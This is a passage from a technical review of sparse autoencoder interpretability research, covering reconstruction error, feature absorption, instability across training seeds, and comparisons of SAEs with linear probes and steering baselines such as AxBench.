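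In 2024 Wes Gurnee reported that replacing a GPT-2 activation with its SAE reconstruction changed the model's next-token probabilities more than replacing it with a random point at the same distance from the original. The change was 2.2 to 4.5 times as large, depending on the layer. This suggested that SAEs systematically miss things the model needs, and that lowering reconstruction error might not help much.

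Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, showed that random perturbations were an unfair baseline for SAE errors. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, but a random perturbation goes equally into all of them, including many that the model may hardly respond to. They instead perturbed each activation along the difference between two other activations, which is a mixture of real features if activations are sums of features. This removed most of the gap between the effects of SAE errors and the baseline. At layer 6 the two effects were nearly the same, but the comparison varied between layers, and Lee and Heimersheim could not explain why.

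SAE errors are damaging, but not unusually so. They disturb the model as much as a random mixture of features does, so they probably contain things the model uses.

### Rival explanations

In *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*, Anders and Bloom (2024) considered whether the imperfect results came from poor training, too few active latents, a dense signal, or wrong assumptions underlying the method. Rare features are another possible explanation, and the main explanations lead to different predictions.

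| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rare features not yet found | Error keeps falling as dictionaries grow | Linear error falls, but total error seems to level off |
| Features with several dimensions | Many latents crowd onto a few common curves | Mixed |
| Dense signals | More latents barely help, but more active ones do | Fits the floor and the fall in nonlinear error |
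| Flaws in training | Better training cuts error at the same size and sparsity | Several fixes have helped, but none has removed the error |

Gao and colleagues favoured something like the dense explanation for their floor. When they trained SAEs on random noise in 768 dimensions, multiplying the number of latents by ten cut the error by only about 9%. On GPT-2 activations, which have the same number of dimensions, it cut the error by about 45%. If activations contain even a little such noise, adding latents will reduce the error more slowly once the SAE has captured the easier structure.

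Some dense signals are meaningful. The most active latents in one set of GPT-2 dictionaries tracked how far into the text a token was, and one of them was active about 40% of the time. Newer training methods may make such signals harder to capture. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind trained the dictionaries in that release with an extra penalty that prevents latents from being active very often. If the model has features that are often active, the SAE must split them among rarer latents or leave them in its reconstruction error.

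Training flaws were part of the problem in 2024. Gao and colleagues found that, without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents stopped activating during training. Their fixes cut that share to 7% in the largest dictionary. Choosing latents badly on each input seems to matter less. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionaries fixed and used a slower search to choose which latents to activate. Unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear error hardly changed.

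These explanations can all be partly true, and their predictions overlap. For example, allowing more active latents helps capture a dense signal, but it also helps with any token that has many features.

### How curves could use up a dictionary

Features with several dimensions could also stop a dictionary from finding rare ones. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a budget problem, in which an SAE has N latents to share among features. Feature i occurs in a fraction pᵢ of inputs, and when it occurs, an SAE that gives it nᵢ latents suffers a loss of Lᵢ(nᵢ). Training looks for the allocation that makes the average loss smallest:

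Σ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ), where Σ nᵢ = N

If every feature is a single direction that is either on or off, one latent captures it and a second adds nothing. A sparse autoencoder with N latents then learns the N most common features, and a larger one always finds more. But if a feature's values lie on a circle, extra latents can lower the loss, because each one can cover a shorter arc and be active less often. If that feature is common enough, using more latents for it may lower the loss more than learning a new, rare feature.

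The number of features a dictionary finds depends on two rates. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on each feature falls as n^−β, where n is the number of latents assigned to it. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N, the total number of latents. If β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α at 0.5 and β at 0.05, ten times as many latents find only five times as many features. In one simulation, the most common feature was a curve and the rest were simple directions. A dictionary of 100 million latents used 97 million of them on the curve and found only 3 million features.

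Michaud and colleagues doubt that real dictionaries behave this badly. They trained SAEs on artificial spheres, and some of the higher-dimensional spheres took up at least 10,000 latents. But when the points also varied in distance from the centre, extra latents stopped helping after about two per dimension, or four for a circle. Real features probably vary like this too, as the weekday circle seems to. If many latents were crowded onto one feature, many of them should also point in almost the same direction, but the team found few such latents in Gemma Scope.

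They leave the question open, partly because nobody knows α. They suggest 0.5 to 0.7, based on how often Gemma Scope latents fire, but the slopes they measured are too shallow to fit any positive α in their formula. Evidence from 2026 is less reassuring about the curves. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* describes curves spreading over extra latents, and according to the survey, this spreading levelled off only far beyond the number of dimensions each curve occupies. Curves therefore seem to waste latents, but only up to a limit.

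### What a residue says about the framing

The possible explanations have different implications for the framing. Rare features would be ordinary directions, so even the strong linear representation hypothesis could still hold. Curved features contradict the assumption that one latent is enough for each feature, but they are compatible with features adding together. Dense signals count against sparsity but may still be linear, as GPT-2's representation of text position suggests. Training flaws count against none of these assumptions. The amount left unexplained therefore can't show which assumption, if any, is wrong.

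A tiny reconstruction error wouldn't prove the framing right either, because an SAE could have no error and still explain nothing. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents, only one active at a time, could reconstruct every activation perfectly by storing a separate direction for each.

A dictionary's reconstruction error is a more direct problem for the goal of listing all of a model's features. An auditor who reads every label in the dictionary has not examined anything in the error, and a small error can have large effects. When Samuel Marks and colleagues built circuits from SAE latents, removing the error terms from the residual stream severely disrupted the circuits. Other decompositions can leave a remainder too. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits weights instead of activations, and adds extra components so that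 the parts sum to the original model.

Researchers had early warning of the problem. Gao and colleagues, who were building SAEs themselves, published both the 10% figure and the floor only weeks after the Golden Gate demonstration, near the start of the rush that Potts describes. They responded by calling for better dictionaries. That was reasonable while training flaws and missing features could still account for much of the error, but it was a weak basis for assuming that scale alone would eliminate it.

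### Attempts to shrink it

One approach is to train SAEs on a narrower domain. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) describes SAEs for Gemma 2 9B trained only on clinical text. They left a smaller error than Gemma Scope's general-purpose SAEs, and less of that error was linear. This supports the idea that general dictionaries have too few latents to cover specialist features. But narrow training is little help to an auditor looking for unexpected behaviour, who doesn't know in advance which kind of text to train on.

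On tokens with massive activations, standard SAEs for three of the models Delisle and Tan studied used about 63 of their 64 active latents on a single dominant direction. Delisle and Tan freed those latents by removing the direction before training and adding it back afterwards. This reduced the error outside that direction by 33.9% in Qwen 2.5 7B, but by only 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models. Even in Qwen, about 22% of the variance outside the dominant direction remained unexplained.

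Anthropic's circuit-tracing researchers switched to a different kind of dictionary, the cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of every later one. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that they tested one with 10 million latents on an 18-layer model, against a set of single-layer transcoders with the same total size. They measured how much of the influence from input to output passed only through latents, with no error term along the way. The share was 61% for the cross-layer transcoder and 37% for the single-layer ones.

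Most of that gain probably came from shorter paths. The average path fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3, so it had fewer chances to meet an error. A second score, for single steps, rose only from 0.78 to 0.80. If each step independently avoids errors with those probabilities, paths of those lengths avoid them about 40% and 60% of the time, close to what the researchers measured.

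## Whether sparse dictionaries find the same units twice

If features are a network's basic units, any two good dictionaries for the same layer should list the same features. A larger dictionary might add features, but it should keep those in the smaller one. Training again from a different random starting point should change only the order of the list. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call units canonical if they are unique, complete and indivisible. Sparse autoencoders have had difficulty meeting each of these requirements.

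### Splitting and absorption

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues reported early evidence that the units found depend on the dictionary's size. One of their latents fired on base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, three latents replaced it, one each for letters, digits and encoded text. The researchers called this feature splitting and conjectured that the finer latents were closer to the true features, which a small dictionary has to combine. Till's argument about common combinations suggests instead that the finer latents are compounds that the sparsity penalty favors.

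Clean splits do little harm, because anyone interested in the general feature can use all the latents it splits into. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found such a split in a Gemma Scope dictionary, with one latent for words starting with a lower-case "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". They also found a more troublesome fault, which they named absorption. A general latent fails to fire on some of the cases its label covers because a more specific latent fires on them instead.

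Their main example comes from layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. One latent looked like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it didn't fire on "short". Another latent, which fires on "short" and "SHORT", carried the information instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a probe for the letter S, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. That was about a fifth of the main latent's similarity, but the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it added roughly as much to the activation along the probe's direction as the main latent does. Ablating the "short" latent greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, but ablating only the part of it that didn't lie along the probe's direction had no significant effect.

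A small calculation shows why training produces this. Suppose "starts with S" and "is the word short" are perpendicular directions of length one, and the model adds them together for the word "short". As with the red square, the penalty falls if one latent is active instead of two, so training points the "short" latent halfway between the two directions, where it can rebuild the whole activation alone. The S latent must then stay off on "short", which it can do by measuring the S direction minus the "short" direction. Its value is still 1 on "sun", but 1 − 1 = 0 on "short". Unlike merging many colours with many shapes, absorption needs no extra latents.

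Chanin and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulation with four features. Their SAE learned all four correctly when they occurred independently, but when one feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature.

"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every language-model SAE it tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. It probably undercounted absorption, because it included only cases where every latent for a word's first letter was inactive and one other latent had by far the largest effect. But spelling is an extreme test, because a given word always has the same first letter. A concept such as deception may have fewer narrow cases that always imply it.

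The same fault also occurs outside spelling. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary with 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary with 1,000, its counterpart did not fire on "Lily", which now had its own latent. Someone using the general latent as a monitor would have no sign that it had stopped covering that name.

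### Missing latents and divisible ones

To test completeness, Leask and colleagues moved latents between GPT-2 dictionaries of different sizes. If adding a latent from the larger dictionary lowers the smaller one's reconstruction error, the latent carries information the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already covered that information, and the combined dictionary includes it twice.

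Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary of 768. One of these 657 fired on the phrase "make sure". On text where it fired, the smaller dictionary's error was 22% higher than on other text, while the larger dictionary's was 13% higher. A small dictionary can be expected to leave things out, and the result is compatible with a fixed list of atoms that larger dictionaries gradually fill in.

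Their test of divisibility challenges that idea more strongly. They took a dictionary of 49,152 latents and trained a second SAE on its decoder directions to see whether each direction was a sum of simpler ones. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four for each direction. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini saw only descriptions of a latent's parts, it picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Some latents in the large dictionary therefore seem to be combinations of latents in a smaller one.

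This doesn't show that the model builds Einstein from those parts. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and its own sparsity constraint could favour compounds too. A direction can also be a sum of others and still be a unit that some circuit reads, as in Bushnaq's elephant example. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist, but their results count against the hope that a large enough SAE would find a final list of them. The researchers advise trying several SAE sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

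### Same data, different seeds

Comparing dictionaries of different sizes doesn't show which size is right. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, avoided that problem by changing only the random seed, which sets an SAE's initial weights. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on a layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They then used an algorithm to pair the latents one to one and maximize their average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner when matched by encoder direction and by decoder direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

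Only 42% of the latents were shared between dictionaries. For dictionaries of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When nine dictionaries were trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary still appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted well where it would fire, but the latent it was paired with in another dictionary was unrelated.

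Larger dictionaries agreed less, while longer training increased agreement. SAEs with the older ReLU design agreed more than TopK ones, even at the same sparsity. Earlier tests on GPT-2 had found more than 90% agreement between seeds, but with smaller ReLU dictionaries. Researchers who adopted SAEs in 2023 and early 2024 therefore had some reason to expect stable results. They then moved to designs that reconstructed activations better for a given number of active latents, the metric they were competing on, and may have given up reproducibility by doing so. Researchers could not have seen this in Gemma Scope, because Google DeepMind had started all of its SAEs from the same seed.

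In the largest of these seed studies, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent in one dictionary reappeared in the others. The average was about 75%. This suggests less instability than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the two sets are not directly comparable because Gerasimov and colleagues used a looser matching rule, requiring a similarity of 0.7 only for decoder directions. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

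| Design | Average active latents (L0) | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |

The ReLU design is more stable than TopK at almost equal reconstruction quality, but it uses nearly three times as many active latents. So designers can gain stability by accepting either worse reconstruction or less sparsity.

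The unstable latents also matter less to the model's predictions. They fire less often, so the team removed four of them for every stable one to make the comparison fair, and removing them still did much less damage. Labels for unstable latents mentioned word fragments more often (39%, against 11% for stable latents) and phrases less often.

Gerasimov and colleagues attribute much of the instability to groups of features that share a few dimensions. In a simulation, they gave 80 features unrelated directions in a 32-dimensional space and confined 20 others to a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but a typical latent for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many sets of directions cover a plane about equally well, so each run learned a different set.

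That would fit the circles and curves found in language models, but the evidence from GPT-2 is less clear-cut. The unstable latents there spread over the equivalent of about 60% of the layer's dimensions, far more than a plane's two. The main directions of that region recurred across seeds, so the runs probably divide up the same structure differently. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim this explains every unstable latent.

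### Latents from random networks

An easy-to-label latent might still reflect nothing the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model described each sampled latent, then used the description to judge whether the right words were marked in other passages.

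At the largest model size, 6.9 billion parameters, the descriptions scored about as well for random networks as for the trained one. In another control, the team fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each word, so a word no longer had a consistent representation, and scores fell almost to chance. A random network still turns the same word into a similar activation each time, which is enough for an SAE to learn a latent for that word, and such latents are easy to describe.

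Latents in random networks mostly fired on one word or a few, whereas those in trained networks fired on a wider variety of words in later layers, as one would expect if they represented more abstract properties. The scores for trained and random networks were also further apart in smaller models, and Bricken and colleagues had found that such scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues' result therefore undermines a common way of judging SAEs more than it undermines SAEs themselves.

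Agreement between seeds is a better test than description scores. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, but the descriptions could still score well.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized parts of the SAE instead of the network. They froze its encoder or decoder at random values, or kept each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. On trained language models, these restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for targeted edits of the model's knowledge, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for ordinary SAEs. The 0.8 limit is loose enough for a direction to change substantially. Even so, scores this close provide little evidence about whether an SAE has found the right directions.

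They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, and gave each SAE the correct number of total and active latents. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, four SAE designs all explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, so the task was possible. BatchTopK, which sets the number of active latents across a batch of inputs instead of for each input, recovered three of the 3,200 features.

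### How far better designs help

Changing the training objective has worked best against absorption. The Matryoshka SAE nests several dictionaries inside one another. In the main version Bussmann and colleagues trained, the first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct the activation on their own, as do the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. A general latent near the start of the list still has to fire on "short", even if a specialized latent near the end also covers it, because the smaller dictionaries don't include the specialized latent.

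On the first-letter test, with an average of 40 active latents, the nested design had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. It also needed only one latent per letter, while BatchTopK needed three. However, it explained 70% of the variance instead of 72% and took about 50% longer to train. Bussmann and colleagues conclude that splitting and absorption come from a short-sighted training objective and are not fundamental limits of SAEs. The result supports their conclusion about absorption, at least on this test.

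Two nested dictionaries won't necessarily agree with each other. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* notes that nesting keeps early latents general but doesn't ensure that the same ones return in each run. Among the designs in the table above, HierarchicalTopK is the most similar to these, since it trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity. It had many more stable latents than TopK with the same number of active latents, but not all of its latents were stable.

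Tuning the sparsity helps somewhat. Reducing the active latents in a TopK SAE from 80 to 32 cut the unstable share from 11.8% to 5.3%, but also lowered the variance explained from 90.2% to 86.2%. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, more training also lowered the unstable share, until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

The usual scores are a poor guide to how much training is enough, because reconstruction can level off long before the latents settle. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. Reconstruction came close to the reference after only 5 million tokens. But for one Gemma 2 2B dictionary, 2% of latents matched the reference at that point, and 29% did after 50 million.

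Another approach combines several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from independently trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. Most of its latents were stable, and it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary dictionary. The list is more dependable, but partly because the method discards latents that did not recur across runs. Some latents also became less stable during the final training, which suggests that the less reproducible directions were useful for reconstruction.

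### Whether the description has to be unique

In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) want researchers to report agreement between runs as a standard measure of quality. If dictionaries differ from run to run, they argue, researchers must label the latents again for each new SAE, and any circuit built from those latents is suspect. Their proposed score pairs the latents of two dictionaries and averages the pairs' cosine similarities. TopK SAEs scored 0.80 on Pythia 160M, which the team takes as proof that high consistency is possible.

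The rarest latents averaged 0.51 and the most common 0.96, so the overall average of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of the latents are the same. Song and colleagues also ranked TopK above ReLU, while Paulo and Belrose found the reverse, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. The difference may arise because Song and colleagues tuned each design for consistency and included the ReLU SAE's many rarely active latents in their average.

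They support their optimism with a theorem. If every activation is an exact sum of k directions from the dictionary, and no two different combinations of k directions give the same sum, then enough examples determine the dictionary uniquely, apart from the order and scale of its entries. Real SAEs leave errors, so they don't meet the first condition. The guarantee also requires 940,800 examples for 16 latents with three active, and for 16,384 latents with 64 active, the number required has more than 360 digits. Training may succeed with far fewer, but the theorem doesn't show that it will.

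Paulo and Belrose draw the opposite lesson from the disagreement between seeds. They think an SAE offers one useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the model uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November review, takes a similar view but still recommends reporting stability across seeds. Song and colleagues reply that even if a description is only useful, it is worth more if it is stable.

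How much uniqueness matters depends on the task. Someone who wants to steer a model towards one topic needs only one latent that works, even if another run would have produced a different one. But even for steering, similar latents from different runs may not be interchangeable. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends checking whether ablating matched latents has the same effect on the output, as well as comparing their directions. In the image model DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed this check rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

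The disagreement is a serious problem for an auditor who wants a complete inventory, because one dictionary leaves out interpretable latents that another run would have found. Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable latents have little effect on prediction is only partly reassuring, because they measured average effects over ordinary text. A dangerous tendency that appears once in a million inputs would hardly change that average.

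## Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Between January and March 2025, three groups tested whether SAEs could be the best tool for practical work despite their incomplete and unstable dictionaries. They compared SAEs with simpler methods on tasks such as detecting a concept in a text or steering a model towards it, and the SAEs mostly did worse.

### Detecting harmful requests

In work published in March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used SAEs to detect users' harmful intent from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. They wanted a task they could describe without mentioning interpretability. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with hard problems such as detecting deception, they should already make something new possible.

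The usual method is a linear probe, which learns a single direction w from labelled examples and scores an activation x as w·x + b. The team expected the probe to do better on familiar data, because it learns from the labels and an SAE does not. They expected SAEs to do better on unfamiliar data. An ordinary probe can use every dimension of the activation, including any that differ between the harmful and harmless examples for irrelevant reasons. A classifier limited to a few SAE latents, for concepts such as danger or violence, should have less opportunity to learn those differences.

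The team built 4,046 training examples from harmful requests in HarmBench and harmless ones in Alpaca, both public datasets. They added jailbreaks, texts meant to make a model drop its safeguards, to some of the harmful requests. They also made some harmful-looking prompts innocuous, for example by asking the model only to count the words in them. The 3,850 examples in the unfamiliar test set came from other sources and used different jailbreaks and different harmless rewrites, such as repeating a text in capital letters.

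The score was the AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. Single latents did much worse and could not fit even the training set. Probes using about 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar data but clearly worse on unfamiliar data, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

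The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions. With hᵢ for the value of latent i and dᵢ for its decoder column, such a probe computes

w·x' + b = Σ hᵢ(w·dᵢ) + constant

and every active latent can contribute. With Gemma Scope's SAE, these probes scored only about 0.002 lower than probes on the original activations when the data were familiar, but 0.048 lower when they were not. The part of the activation that the SAE left out hardly mattered until the inputs became unusual.

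Smith and colleagues consider four explanations for the SAEs' failure. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, even in a perfect dictionary. The SAE may have learned the right concepts in distorted form, or it may have missed some of them. Finally, accidental patterns may have latents as good as those for the real signal, so limiting a probe to a few latents would not stop it from relying on those patterns. The team suspects a mixture. Missing concepts are plausible, since SAEs missed many known features in the artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues.

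SAEs did help in preparing the data. One of the latents that best separated the two training sets seemed to respond to question marks, and the team realized that only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before comparing the methods. This also helped the linear probe, which could no longer learn those differences, so the comparison somewhat understates how useful the SAEs were.

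### What "deprioritising" meant

After these results, the team gave lower priority to research on understanding and improving SAEs "for the moment". It kept SAEs as a tool and encouraged others to work on their faults, particularly those that limit practical use. It planned to turn to interpretability projects on model diffing, models deliberately trained to deceive, and models that reason at length before answering. Google DeepMind later released another set of SAEs, Gemma Scope 2.

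The harmful-intent experiment was only one reason for the decision. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, also cited failures on other tasks, faults such as absorption, and the small number of successes that went beyond discovery or contrived settings. He argued that it shouldn't be so hard to find good uses for a method that works well.

Sam Marks, whose work builds circuits from SAE latents, objected to how the team interpreted the experiment. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce sparse probes that generalize better than ordinary ones. The experiment tests whether classifiers work better when they depend on a few understandable concepts, and that could be false however well SAEs decompose activations. Marks would have preferred a test in which people read the latents' labels and exclude the irrelevant ones, because it would use the interpretability that distinguishes SAE latents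 from any other list of numbers. Nanda replied that harmful intent is the kind of concept people need to detect, so a large gap counts against SAEs whatever its cause.

### A hundred and thirteen classification tasks

A single task might have suited SAEs badly. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had already tested them on 113 tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, including whether a name belongs to a basketball player, whether a headline appeared on a front page and whether a tweet expresses happiness. Engels had used SAEs to find the weekday circles, and Nanda was the senior author, so people who had worked on the method ran the test.

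For each task, they recorded Gemma 2 9B's activation at the last token of each text. Their SAE probe used the latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them. The alternatives were logistic regression, which is a standard linear probe, and four other common classifiers.

With so many SAEs and settings to choose from, some would outperform simpler methods by luck. The team therefore chose the method that did best on validation data for each task, before looking at test results, and compared performance with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes lowered average test performance slightly.

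The team had expected SAEs to help more when data were poor. They reduced the number of training examples to as few as two, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half the labels at random. On average, SAEs did not meaningfully improve results in any of these conditions. For flipped labels, the team compared one SAE probe with logistic regression, because they could not use corrupted validation data to choose a method.

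They made the same direct comparison on eight datasets where the test texts differed in kind from the training texts, and logistic regression again did better. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent scored 0.99 on this in English, but only 0.64 after the team translated the texts into French. The latent didn't fire on the French phrase at all, which its label, "mentions of living rooms", gave no reason to expect.

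Anthropic researchers reported a slight advantage for SAE probes in October 2024, and Kantamneni and colleagues looked for the reason. The earlier work used one dataset. Its SAE probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, and its baseline did the same with each coordinate of the activation. That baseline was weak because individual activation coordinates have no particular meaning. When Kantamneni and colleagues had SAE probes use the whole text, the probes' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It dropped to 8.7% when the competing probes could also use the whole text and learn which words to weight most heavily.

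The SAEs' interpretability also came close to giving them an advantage over simpler methods in some cases. One latent fired on ungrammatical sentences in a well-known grammar dataset, including many that the dataset labelled as grammatical. A vote among three language models suggested that about 25% of the labels were wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, this latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression, probably because the SAE had learned it without using the faulty labels. But an ordinary probe had also flagged such sentences, so finding the problem didn't require an SAE.

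Across eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, performance on these tasks improved only slightly, and the trend was not statistically significant, although reconstruction improved over the same period. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* concludes that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness. The researchers don't regard their study as a general refutation of SAEs. Like Marks, they acknowledge that even the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

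### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering as well as detection. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B, taken from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents. A language model wrote 144 training examples for each concept, at a cost of less than a cent per concept.

Another language model scored steering by rating each answer 0, 1 or 2 separately for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a single 0 makes the overall score 0, so a steered model gets no credit for mentioning the concept if it ignores the instruction. The table shows average scores for some of the methods.

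| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen using the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 |
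| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Difference in means is among the simplest methods in the table. It averages the activations on texts that contain a concept, subtracts the average on texts that don't, and uses the result as a direction. It beat the SAEs at detection. It also beat them at steering, but by a smaller margin, doing better on about 59% of concepts.

Much of the SAEs' detection problem came from their labels. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to pick a latent, instead of relying on published labels, the average score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionaries often contained a useful latent with a misleading label. They acknowledge that the labels tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts, and that this partly explains the SAEs' poor results.

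Choosing a better detector did not improve steering, though. The contrast was sharper for the linear probe, which was among the best methods for detection but worse than the SAEs for steering. This fits Garg, Kleinberg and Peng's point that the best direction for reading a feature need not be the one the model uses to write it.

ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, also steers by adding a single direction to the activation. It scored more than three times as high as the SAEs, so this method of steering doesn't explain the SAEs' low score. Either the SAE dictionaries contained poor directions for these concepts, or the researchers chose the wrong directions from them.

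### How much better SAEs can steer

Several replies attribute the steering gap to how researchers chose latents. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) reports that most of the gap closes when researchers choose latents by their effect on the model's output, and that the texts that activate a latent are a poor guide to how well it steers. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) selected latents using a measure based on the model's confidence in its next token, which raised the average steering score on Gemma 2 2B from 0.133 to 0.328. The relative gain was smallest on Gemma 2 9B, the largest of the three models they tested.

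*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, May 2026) is the most direct reply to AxBench. It relabelled latents using Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums whose users tag their own posts. A latent became a candidate for the label "baseball" if it was active on a large share of the words in posts with that tag and rarely active in other posts. Jørgensen and Hansen discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with little effect on the output, then kept the 50 best matches from each forum.

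On several forums, the resulting latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. LoRA scored 0.602 and 0.580 at the two layers tested there, while SAEs scored 0.191 and 0.140, so matching LoRA means raising the SAEs' scores three- or fourfold. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with an "alcohol" latent and asked for the French for "good evening", the model's answer, which scored 1.5, gave the correct translation and then added advice to drink responsibly.

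Jørgensen and Hansen changed several things at once. They used better labels, but the latents they selected also seem to have been better, because these beat randomly chosen ones even when both sets kept their original labels. Removing the check on each latent's output effect made only a modest difference, and so did using less sparse SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose the steering strength separately for each latent and present this as a departure from AxBench. But Wu and colleagues report choosing it separately for each concept in AxBench too, so this probably explains little of the improvement.

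The comparison with LoRA is uncertain because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's scores from AxBench instead of running it on their own concepts, and they used different layers. Prompting did better on the new labels than on the old ones, perhaps because the new labels were simpler, so LoRA might have improved too. A stronger test would run every method on the same concepts. The "nearly on par" result also didn't extend to Llama 3.1 8B, which they could not steer well.

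Keeping only the best matches also changes what the comparison tests. Doing so shows that some latents steer well towards the concepts they represent, which undermines the harsher reading of AxBench, but it doesn't help someone who needs a concept that is not among the matches. Anyone with enough tagged posts to find a baseball latent could instead use them to compute a difference in means, without training an SAE.

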